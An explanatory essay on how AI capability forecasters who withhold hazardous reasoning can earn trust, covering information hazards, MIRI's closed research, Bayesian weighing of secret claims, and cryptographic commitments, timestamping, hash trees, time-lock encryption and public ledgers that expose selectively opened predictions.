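# Earning trust for AI capability forecasts whose reasoning is too dangerous to publish

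## Why a forecast without published reasons is hard to trust

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters usually publish their reasons, such as a trend in test scores or an estimate of how much computing power an ability requires. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step that seems wrong. Some forecasters, however, withhold some of their arguments and evidence because they think publishing them would help someone build a dangerous system sooner. Readers who can't see this hidden reasoning get little more than a date and a probability, yet funders, governments and researchers have to plan around such forecasts. It therefore matters whether forecasters can earn trust in other ways, such as committing to predictions in advance, building a scored record, staking money, or letting a few outsiders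 read the secret argument.

In a 2019 essay, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an AI organisation that claimed artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably near. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The organisation also said that many of its reasons were secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's replied, in her paraphrase, that this was a really good lie, one "that can't be disproven". Taylor did not name the organisation, though readers took it to be MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

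A forecast with secret reasons is hard to trust even if the forecaster is sincere, because secrecy protects bad reasons from criticism whether the forecaster believes them or made them up. The forecast itself can be checked once its date arrives, since AGI will either exist by then or not, but nobody can check whether the secret reasons were any good. Progress since 2019 has fit the views of people who expected powerful AI early much better than the views of people who scoffed at them, but a forecaster can get the date right on terrible grounds.

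### How true information can do harm

Some reasons may be too dangerous to publish. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories matter here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to consider, and will find a workable one sooner if a serious person points to it.

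Arguments about when AI will gain a capability are more likely to contain hints about promising research than detailed technical instructions, which are rare. A hint might be that two known techniques fit together, or that a neglected line of work is the one to watch.

Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, so even saying "I have reasons I can't tell you" carries some risk. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to carry on as though it did not exist. He noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on protection from scrutiny.

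### What MIRI closed, and what became of it

MIRI (2018) had acted on worries of this kind the year before Taylor's essay, announcing that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The researchers wanted what they called deconfusion, which means making concepts clear enough that one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. They could not predict what else a clearer concept might make possible. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster, and MIRI would want to spread a result like that widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to how people discovered modern machine learning.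 Since nobody could tell in advance which kind a result would be, MIRI argued for delay, possibly a very long one.

Another reason was psychological. Researchers reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and thinking more freely when everyone in the room knew that nothing would be shared outside it. The remaining reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, writing things up took time, and staff doubted that half-formed thoughts would be useful to anyone else. In the announcement, MIRI also acknowledged substantial drawbacks, including that prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting.

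All this covered research results, not timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive). On timelines, MIRI wrote openly that many staff found early dates at least plausible and that they disagreed among themselves. The announcement also contains an argument that is in tension with the claim Taylor reported. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's new concepts would have little time to influence anyone's capabilities research, so the danger of publishing them would matter less and the case for keeping them secret would be weaker.

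Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and the co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its first priorities. It later published its researchers' estimates of the time until AGI from a poll that autumn, which had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Most of the closed research is still unpublished, so outsiders have only the assessment of the people who ran it and cannot tell whether it was dangerous, unsuccessful, or both.

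### Safety secrets and trade secrets

Forecasts made in 2026 rely on withheld material in more ordinary ways. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model that uses an estimate of how much AI already speeds up programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated a factor of two. He was weighing a study that found 1.04 to 1.2, an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic that averaged 4, and "a private estimate" of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered AI research labour as a whole. Readers can see Greenblatt's number and where it enters the forecast, but not how he got it.

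Laboratory staff make many forecasts of this kind. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that some company researchers whom the forecasters respect kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would automate AI research sooner than the forecasters expected. The forecasters counted these predictions as evidence but did not give them much weight, since many other researchers expect later dates.

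In the bigger November 2026 case, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Since October 2025, a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that faster growth in the computing power used to train models could not explain the change, but the public version of METR's report leaves out the specific evidence for that judgement. METR also offered what it called a guess, that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

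Because of this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss its human ones than have the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

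In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings than he was when he wrote an earlier explainer that largely confirmed them. He thinks the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, as distinct from training, is a likely driver of the speed-up. He also objects that evidence about automating AI research does not show that superintelligence follows quickly. Anyone can assess the objection about superintelligence by reasoning alone, but checking the claim about experiments requires Anthropic's internal figures, so the public has to rely on someone else's account of them.

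Readers can't tell from a redaction whether the missing evidence was dangerous or just confidential. Details of a laboratory's computing budget would interest competitors whether or not they would help anyone do harm. The phrase "information hazard" doesn't separate the two cases, because Bostrom included the risk that a rival firm obtains one's intellectual property among his hazards. A more useful distinction is whether the secrecy is meant to protect the owner's lead or to protect everybody else. The same file can be both a trade secret and a safety secret, and a company has an obvious incentive to describe a trade secret as a safety secret.

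An organization may withhold information for reasons other than danger. MIRI (2025) told donors that it withheld exhaustive lists of outputs and budgets because it wanted room to try many odd things without having to justify each one, not because of its closed research stance.

### Which part of the forecast is dangerous

A forecast has at least four parts, though people who say "the reasons are secret" usually treat it as a single thing. An invented example is "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will design a working computer chip unaided, because two known training methods turn out to combine well, as an unpublished experiment shows." The event is an AI system designing the chip unaided by the end of 2028, the probability is 60%, the reasoning is that the two methods combine well, and the evidence is the experiment.

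The evidence behind a forecast is mostly a data hazard, since others can use the results and code to skip the work. The reasoning is an idea hazard, and a severe one if a single sentence is enough to get a competent team started. The predicted event can also be an idea hazard if it is a very specific capability, because people then learn what to aim at, although "AGI by 2035" reveals almost nothing.

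Publishing a bare probability is usually harmless, but some people have treated even that as sensitive. In the discussion below Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts wanted to take early AGI seriously and demanded confidentiality about it. They feared that other people would conclude AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was risky. This is one person's memory of a confidential event, so it is weak evidence, but the worry is coherent. The probability would be an attention hazard because the number alone could draw attention to AI.

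A forecaster who must hide one part of a forecast can often publish the others. For example, someone whose experiment is too dangerous to describe can still state the event and its probability, and say roughly how much of the estimate rests on the hidden part and how much on base rates (how often comparable things have happened). Doing so has little downside and lets readers see how much they are being asked to take on faith.

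### What a bare assertion is worth

Suppose 100 people are in a position to say "AGI is near, and I can't tell you why". Ten of them have sound reasons. Of those ten, 90% would make the claim, which gives nine people. Of the other ninety, 30% would make it too, whether from self-deception, ambition or honest error, which gives twenty-seven. A listener who hears the claim is therefore facing one of thirty-six people, nine of whom have sound reasons:

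9 / (9 + 27) = 25%

Hearing the claim raises the probability that the speaker has sound reasons from 10% to 25%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A speaker with sound reasons is three times as likely to make the claim as one without (90% against 30%), and this ratio is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Raising the 90% to 100% barely increases belief, because honest people with good reasons mostly speak up already. Changing the 30% matters much more. If 60% of the people without sound reasons would make the claim, belief reaches only 14%. If just 3% would, it reaches 77%. A way of earning trust therefore works to the extent that it makes it harder for people without sound reasons to make the claim.

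A listener can also believe the speaker without accepting the forecast. Suppose the listener would put the event at 70% if the hidden reasoning were sound and at 20% if it were not, and that hearing the claim raises their overall probability from 25% to 32.5%. That increase may justify some easy precautions, but the result is still far below the 70% the speaker may feel entitled to.

Repetition makes a forecast harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a second person who endorses it has examined the hidden reasoning independently or is only passing on the first person's conclusion. If the second person has examined it independently and is as reliable as the first, belief that the reasoning is sound rises from 25% to 50%. If they are only passing on the conclusion, it should stay at 25%. Around the time of Taylor's essay, people close to the AI safety community complained that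 worry about early AGI was spreading from respected figures to everyone around them, mostly without the arguments, so that many people's beliefs might depend on a few private judgements.

### The quarrel over secrecy

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Taylor on this point. He advised people trying to work out what is true to rely mainly on public information and not give much weight to supposed secret information, though he was less persuaded by her wider argument that incentives push AI forecasts towards early dates. The arithmetic above supports his advice. His own views have since changed a great deal. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts his new forecasts among the prominent reactions to the METR report; he now sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. This does not quite go against his 2019 advice, because METR is an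 outside body that inspected the data and published most of its figures rather than simply asserting its conclusions.

Others in the 2019 debate listed the harms of keeping timelines out of public argument. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about dates nobody has criticised, and so to work on the wrong things. They waste effort reconstructing one another's arguments and guessing whom to trust. It becomes harder to build common knowledge and the coordination that depends on it. The field also loses credibility with outsiders, including the AI researchers it most needs to persuade.

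A cleverer argument from the same debate is that forecasting is so hard that any given secret argument is probably wrong, so publishing it would reveal little. This is somewhat persuasive against a forecaster who is unsure of the conclusion but certain that publishing the reasoning is dangerous. But it doesn't apply to the evidence, because an experimental result remains true and useful to a competitor even if the forecast based on it is wrong.

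Nuclear physics offers an argument for keeping some reasoning secret. A few people once had private insight into whether a bomb was technically possible, and it is hard to maintain that they owed the public a full account of it. Bostrom cites Leo Szilard as evidence that physicists could have seen the danger as early as 1933. If people always dismiss secret reasons, a present-day Szilard must either publish something harmful or accept a reputation as a crank. Researchers who foresee that choice may avoid dangerous ideas altogether, which MIRI described as flinching.

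Secrecy also distorts public debate. If someone publishes an essay arguing that biological weapons are too difficult to make for anyone to worry about, an expert who knows better may say nothing, because a rebuttal would amount to instructions for making them. Readers then take the silence for agreement.

The sceptics are right about how much a stranger should believe, but the defenders are also right that a stranger's low belief doesn't prove the forecaster is acting in bad faith. Taylor replied to the defenders that a forecaster with a real secret has options short of publication, such as arguing from historical cases or showing the material to someone both sides trust. A forecaster who refuses every such option may still be telling the truth, but has given listeners no reason to raise their belief above 25%.

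To do better, a forecaster needs a procedure that someone without sound reasons would find hard to imitate. Five questions apply to any procedure of this kind:

1. Was the forecast fixed in advance? A forecaster who can adjust the wording or the date afterwards will always have been right. A commitment, a short published string that fixes a message without revealing it, deals with this and with nothing else on the list.
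2. Is the record complete? Ten secret predictions, of which the public sees only the two that came true, are worth less than no record at all.
3. Does it show skill? Some events were likely anyway, and among enough forecasters a few will look brilliant by luck.
4. Is the hidden reasoning sound? A good record on last year's benchmarks is only indirect evidence about an argument concerning AGI, so at some point somebody has to examine the argument itself.
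5. Is the secrecy justified? The reasoning may be excellent and perfectly safe to publish, in which case the forecaster is protecting a commercial lead, or an ego, and the public is bearing the cost.

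## How a cryptographic commitment seals a forecast

### Anagrams and envelopes

Scientists sealed their claims long before computers existed. In 1610 Galileo saw what he took for two companions beside Saturn (they were its rings) and sent other astronomers a jumble of 37 letters. He later rearranged them into a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple." If someone else had announced the discovery in the meantime, the letters would have supported his claim to have made it first. Robert Hooke published the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv* for the same purpose in 1676. Two years later he unscrambled it as *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs.

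Anagrams make poor seals. Hooke's 14 letters have only about 1.2 billion arrangements, so a modern computer could list them all and pick out the ones that are Latin. A longer anagram is harder to crack but easier to cheat with, because it may have several sensible solutions. Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into a clumsy Latin greeting to the twin children of Mars, and wrongly concluded that Galileo had found the planet's two moons, which nobody saw until 1877.

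The French Academy of Sciences offered a sturdier method. It accepted sealed envelopes, dated them, and kept them shut until the author asked for them. Lavoisier deposited one in November 1772, reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and then continued his experiments. An envelope can hold a whole argument, but everyone has to trust the Academy to date it correctly and not to open it or swap the contents. The author may also never return to claim it. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent an envelope from his army post in 1940 and died a few months later, and the Academy opened it in 2000.

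### Hiding and binding

A cryptographic commitment does the envelope's job without the Academy. The usual recipe is

c = H(salt | message)

The message is the text of the forecast, the salt is a long random string, and the bar means joining the two end to end. H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but the only known way to recover a file from its hash is to guess files and hash them.

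*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auditing AI models without seeing inside them, requires a commitment to be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same string to two different messages. There are more possible files than 256-bit strings, so some pairs of files must share a SHA-256 hash. The commitment is still binding because finding such a pair, called a collision, would take about 2^128 attempts by the best general method, far beyond any computer.

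James Randi, a magician who debunked psychics, once used a commitment that was neither hiding nor binding. His foundation had put an object in a box, challenged psychics to describe it, and published a few short lines of digits as a commitment to the contents. In *James Randi owes me a million dollars*, Blaze describes how he and Jutta Degener recognised the first ten digits as the book number of a 1995 dictionary. The remaining digits led them to the fourteenth entry from the bottom of page 275, "compact disc", so the commitment did not hide the contents. It was not binding either, because Randi had never published the decoding rule. Someone who read the final "14" as "first column, fourth entry" could use the same digits to claim that the box held the Communist Manifesto.

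A real hash function can fail too. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the result, and published an MD5 hash of their prediction. They had actually prepared twelve PDF files with that same hash, each naming a different winner. Other researchers had already found MD5 collisions in 2004.

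Their method computed filler for any two documents that made their hashes match. Twelve documents needed eleven collisions, just as a knockout tournament with twelve players needs eleven matches. Each collision took less than two days on the PlayStation and an ordinary quad-core computer. They hid the filler in an invisible image inside each PDF, so a reader who opened one file would have seen a single name and no hint of the other eleven. They started with eight candidates and added four after the announcement of that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

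A forecaster can avoid this by using SHA-256 or something stronger. Plain text helps as well, because it leaves nowhere to hide filler.

### Sealing one forecast

Take the invented forecast about chip design from the previous section. Sealing and opening it would go like this.

1. **Write the message.** "Jane Doe, 5 December 2026. By 31 December 2028 an AI system will have designed a working computer chip unaided. Probability 60%. This counts as true if, by 1 March 2029, the manufacturer or a peer-reviewed paper reports a chip that passed its functional tests, with no human edits to the design files. Otherwise it counts as false." The last two sentences are the resolution rule, which decides whether the forecast came true.
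2. **Add the salt.** The forecaster has the computer generate 128 random bits, writes them as 32 characters, and puts them in front of the message.
3. **Hash the file** with SHA-256 and keep an exact copy. Some common tools add an invisible line break at the end of a text, and one stray line break is enough to make an honest opening fail.
4. **Publish** the 64-character result along with the name of the hash function and the layout of the file, which is the part Randi left out. Get outside evidence of the date.
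5. **Open it.** After the resolution date, the forecaster publishes the salt and the message.
6. **Verify.** Anyone can hash the two together and compare the result with the published string. If they match, readers apply the resolution rule.

Jane Doe's name belongs inside the message because anyone can copy a published hash. In January 2011 a user of the forum LessWrong called Quirinus_Quirrell posted *a sealed prediction*, a hash with a promise to write about the subject later. One commenter joked that he had made a prediction with exactly the same hash the day before. A real thief could wait until the text was revealed and then claim it as his own, but the theft would be obvious if the text began with someone else's name.

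The salt should have a fixed length or a marker where it ends. Otherwise, a forecaster whose message began "It is false that" could later claim those words were part of the salt.

Losing the file is as bad as refusing to reveal it, since outsiders can't tell the difference. So Jane Doe should keep more than one copy, although each extra copy makes the dangerous argument easier to steal.

### Why the salt matters

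Hashing alone does not hide a short message, because people can hash their guesses. Suppose a forecaster always writes "Laboratory L will reach milestone M by month T, with probability P", and readers know this. With 10 laboratories, 20 milestones, 120 months and whole-number probabilities from 1% to 99%, the template has

10 × 20 × 120 × 99 = 2,376,000

versions. A laptop can hash all of them in seconds and see which one matches the published string.

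A 128-bit salt multiplies the number of guesses an attacker may need by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion combinations a second would need roughly 10^19 years to run through every salt for one version of the forecast. The salt also protects long texts, because a rival who has already thought of the dangerous idea can't confirm that the text contains it by hashing a likely wording.

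All this assumes that the salt is random, which is hard to judge by looking at it. The US government's standard elliptic curves, which are used in encryption and signatures, came with unexplained "seeds" that looked random. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story about them was that a mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA) had hashed a joke about deserving a raise. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers showed that the seeds came from a simple random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, calculated that someone free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen usable outputs, would have had barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing each 160-bit seed.

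The discovery did no harm because nobody needed those seeds to be secret, but a guessable salt could expose a sealed forecast. A salt with 30 bits of randomness has about a billion possible values, which makes about 2.5 × 10^15 combinations with the template above. A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could test them all in about three days. The secure random generator in any modern operating system can produce a strong enough salt, as can fifty rolls of an ordinary die, which give slightly more than 128 bits.

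Someone with unlimited computing power could still defeat a 128-bit salt by trying every combination of salt and version. With a 512-bit salt, each of the 2,376,000 versions would match the published string with about 2^256 different salts, so no amount of computing could show which version the forecaster had sealed. The 512-bit salt is 96 characters longer.

### Proving the date

A commitment fixes the text once the string appears, but the string carries no date, and authors can edit their own web pages. Several of Quirrell's readers therefore copied the hash into comments that he could not edit, and one pointed out that LessWrong marked edited comments with an asterisk but did not mark edited posts. Quirrell answered that if he needed to fake a prediction that badly, he would find a security hole and edit everyone's comments. The Internet Archive saved the page in early 2012, about a year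 after he posted it, so for the first year the evidence for the date is the forum's database and the testimony of people who were there.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a better method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The author sends the hash to a service, which adds the date and signs the result. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. The service never sees the document, so timestamping it does not reveal its contents.

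A dishonest service could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore had the service add a hash to each certificate linking it to the previous one. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to redo all the later ones, but its other customers already hold copies of those. The company they later founded also printed a hash every week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, where it would have been hard to alter afterwards.

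Many commercial services offer only a signed date, so their customers rely on the service's honesty and on the security of its signature. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, relies on neither. It combines many people's hashes into one and writes that into Bitcoin's public record of transactions. Each block of that record contains a hash of the previous block, and producing a block takes an enormous amount of computation. Anyone changing an old entry would have to redo that computation for every block since. Bitcoin's timestamps can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a forecast about 2028.

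### Opening one part of a forecast

A single hash covers the whole file, so the forecaster has to reveal all of it or none of it. That is a problem when the event and the probability are safe to publish but the reasoning is not. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, lets the forecaster reveal the event and the probability while keeping the reasoning secret.

Jane Doe could split her forecast into its four parts and hash each one with its own salt, calling the results E for the event, P for the probability, R for the reasoning and D for the evidence (the data). She then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

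left = H(E | P)

right = H(R | D)

root = H(left | right)

She publishes only the root. To open the probability, she reveals "60%", its salt, and the two hashes E and right. A reader computes P from the probability and its salt, then left, then the root, and checks that the result matches the published root. The reader learns nothing about the reasoning or the experiment, but knows that she has not changed them since she published the root.

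The proof stays short even when the tree is large. Opening one item out of a thousand takes ten extra hashes, and one out of a million takes twenty. Each of the four parts needs its own salt, because opening one part would reveal a shared salt and people could go back to guessing the others.

For hidden reasoning, the most useful feature of a commitment may be that its parts can be revealed separately. Jane Doe can reveal the event and the probability to everybody in 2029 without ever publishing the reasoning. She can still show the reasoning to one trusted reviewer, who can check it against the root and confirm that she wrote it in 2026, before the answer was known. Anthropic similarly uses commitments to register software flaws that it cannot safely describe yet.

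### Seals that open without the author

A forecaster who turns out to be wrong has good reason to keep the forecast sealed. Time-lock encryption removes that choice by making the text readable after a certain time, even if the author objects.

In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one way to encrypt a text so that others can read it only after a long delay. The key to the text is the answer to a long calculation. Start with 2, square it, take the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeat with the result, for t rounds in total. Each step needs the result of the last, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation. The author knows the two prime factors of n, which provide a shortcut, and can therefore compute the key in moments, while everyone else needs years.

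It is hard to predict how many years a time-lock puzzle will take to solve. In 1999 Rivest published one that he meant to last about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running the computation on a home computer for about three and a half years.

In another approach, a group of organisations jointly releases a key on a set date. The timing is much more accurate, but a large enough subset of the members could collude to open everything early.

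The simplest approach is to trust one operator. An AI worker who posts as George built a free web application that works this way. It publishes a salted SHA-256 hash of each claim, stores the claim in encrypted form, and reveals it automatically on the chosen date. Users cannot delete a sealed claim. George acknowledges that he could decrypt any claim early. The application also sends each claim to OpenAI's content filter before sealing it. That is fine for most predictions, but a forecaster with a dangerous idea about how to build AGI would not want to send it to an AI company.

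A time-locked file contains the entire encrypted text, so anyone can save a copy and wait for a way to break the encryption. A hash doesn't carry this risk, because nobody will ever reconstruct a ten-page argument from the 32 bytes of a SHA-256 hash. Time-lock encryption therefore suits only reasoning whose danger will expire, such as an inference from a company's unreleased product plans. Using it for instructions that will be just as harmful in 2040 would be reckless. A forecaster who is unsure whether the danger will pass should use an ordinary commitment, because nobody can recall a time-locked file once other people have copies.

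### How long a seal lasts

Quirrell used SHA-1 in 2011, and a commenter warned him that someone would probably break it soon. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, and in 2020 others showed how to give two documents the same hash even when they begin with different chosen text.

This does limited damage to the 2011 seal, because a cheat has to construct both documents before publishing the hash, as Stevens and colleagues did with their twelve PDFs. Quirrell would have needed a SHA-1 collision in January 2011, six years before the first publicly known one. Finding a second text that matches his old hash is much harder, and nobody has a practical way to do that even for MD5. A seal made while its hash function was sound stays binding after collisions are found, as long as readers can be sure when the seal was made.

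Quirrell also answered the warning by posting SHA-512, SHA-384 and MD5 hashes of the same text. To cheat, he would now need two texts that collide under all four functions. Another commenter objected that the extra hashes might together reveal something about the text. This is a reasonable worry in principle, because publishing several hashes of a message is at least as binding as publishing the strongest one, but hides the message no better than the weakest. Nearly eight years later, a commenter noted that Quirrell had still not revealed the text.

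In the second half of 2026, AI systems raised the question of how long cryptography will remain secure. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a version of the AES cipher reduced from ten rounds to seven. For hash functions, it reported only gains of less than tenfold, in attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon. Anthropic did not report a tenfold gain against SHA-256, and even that would only reduce the work of finding a collision from 2^128 steps to about 2^125, which is still infeasible.

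In November Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a new signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. Timestamping services will probably have to move to ML-DSA or something like it, so the attack could affect how well a timestamp proves a forecast's date. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than older attacks that were already impractical. The group expects the new attack to improve.

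More serious news came in December, when Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a US government statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They did not say which algorithms were weak.

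Outsiders have had to infer that from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told organisations to look for nearly every commonly used elliptic curve except two larger ones, and did not flag RSA, an older system based on multiplying large primes. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), reads the advice much the same way. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, lists further hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, the most widely used of these curves, in the cryptographer's sense. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected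 too.

None of this points to a weakness in SHA-256. Its absence from the NSA's list is only mild evidence that it is secure, because the list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, and one would not expect a hash function there anyway. Still, based on what is publicly known, some of the signatures behind timestamps are vulnerable, but the commitments themselves are secure.

If Valsorda is right, somebody with the attack could compute the private key of a timestamping service that signs with a 256-bit curve, and use it to sign any date. A certificate dated 2024 would be weak evidence if its owner first showed it to anyone in 2027. It would remain good evidence if someone could show that it existed before the attack did. But Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders don't know the cutoff date.

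Forecasters who hold such certificates should get a new timestamp on them now, either from a service that uses RSA with long keys or ML-DSA, or from OpenTimestamps. OpenTimestamps relies on Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit curve only to control who can spend coins. The order of Bitcoin's blocks depends on SHA-256 and accumulated computing work, so a break in the curve would put people's money at risk long before it undermined a timestamp from 2026.

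Time-locks are at greater risk. The NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same strength as the suspect ones. Drand, the best-known network for releasing keys on a schedule, depends on pairing-based cryptography. Anyone who could break drand's curve could compute all its future keys and immediately read every text locked with them. Nobody has said publicly that the attack can break that curve, but a forecaster whose reasoning is dangerous should not assume the curve is safe.

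Valsorda's detective work also shows how surrounding information can reveal a secret. The government named no algorithm, but he reached a probable answer within hours from what the advice left out. A salted hash reveals nothing about a forecast, but a title published beside it might. George's application calls for a public "premise" as a teaser for each claim. In *Raymond makes a psychic prediction for 2006*, the Microsoft blogger Raymond posted a program for hashing his forecast that also prints the message's length, which would help anyone trying to guess the message. A forecaster who needs secrecy should publish the hash and as little as possible beside it.

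Even a perfect seal proves only that a certain text existed by a certain date. The text may be wrong, and the forecaster may have sealed others as well. A forecaster could put all 2,376,000 versions of the template into one hash tree in a few seconds, publish a single root, and later reveal whichever version came true.

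## How sealed forecasts can be gamed, and the rules that prevent it

### Showing only the hits

On 13 July 2014 Germany beat Argentina 1-0 in the football World Cup final, with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. A Twitter account had posted all of this before the match, along with a claim that FIFA, the sport's governing body, was corrupt. The dates on the posts were genuine, and the account gained more than 45,000 followers. According to IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014), the owner had posted many possible outcomes and deleted the wrong ones. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) describes a safer version of the trick, in which the owner locks the account so that outsiders can't read it, posts every outcome, deletes the wrong ones, and then unlocks it.

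Sealed forecasts make this even easier. The account's owner got caught because other people had read the wrong posts and taken screenshots. Nobody can read a sealed forecast until it is opened, so a cheat doesn't have to delete the wrong ones, only leave them sealed. This selective opening works even when the cryptography has no flaws.

Ten yes-or-no events have 2^10 = 1,024 possible joint outcomes. Someone who seals a separate forecast for each one will hold a perfect prophecy of all ten events, whatever happens. A less ambitious cheat could seal sixty forecasts of unrelated events that each have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is

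1 − 0.95^60 = 95.4%

and the chance of two or more is 81%.

Suppose, generously, that a forecaster with sound reasons would always have a correct forecast to show. If readers know that only one forecast was sealed, and that the event had a 5% chance, a hit is twenty times as likely from such a forecaster as from a guesser. It raises a reader's belief that the forecaster has sound reasons from 10% to 69%. If readers must allow for sixty sealed forecasts of independent events, each with a 5% chance, a guesser would have a 95.4% chance of at least one hit. The Bayes factor is then about 1.05, and the same hit raises the belief from 10% to only 10.4%.

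Lumley (2014), in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, pointed out that a Twitter post can prove someone made a prediction but not that they made no others. He would have been impressed if many people had shared the predictions before the match, or if even one post had predicted something very improbable, such as Germany's 7-1 win over Brazil in the semi-final. A correct, improbable forecast is less convincing if it was sealed, because it may be one of millions that the forecaster put in a hash tree.

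### A ledger that shows every seal

The remedy is a ledger, a public list of all of a forecaster's commitments. Each entry should contain:

- its number and date;
- the commitment, and how many forecasts it covers;
- the date by which the forecaster will open it;
- any parts that the forecaster intends to keep sealed after that date;
- a hash of the previous entry.

The last item makes deletions visible, just as Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates exposed backdating. A forecaster who removed entry 17 would have to redo every later entry, which would change the newest hash, and other people may already have saved the original. A forecaster could still show different readers different versions of the ledger, so readers need to compare the newest hash with one another or find it in a place everybody sees.

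Readers also need to be able to see how many forecasts were sealed, because the root of a hash tree doesn't show the number. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing whether tools can spot growing fields of science. It fixes every list at twenty topics, because a success would prove nothing if the list could be lengthened until it contained one. For the two newest lists, Gracia also published a separate salted hash for each of the twenty positions, so readers can count them and Gracia can reveal one topic without revealing the other nineteen.

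Forecasters make mistakes, so a ledger needs a rule for withdrawals. Gracia found that four sealed lists contained the same topic more than once, replaced them before anyone else had seen them, and recorded the withdrawals instead of erasing the old versions. That seems fair when the mistake is found within days and the outcome is years away. Letting forecasters withdraw predictions once news suggests they are wrong would be unfair, because it is an early form of selective opening. A sensible rule would allow withdrawals for about a week and count later ones as misses.

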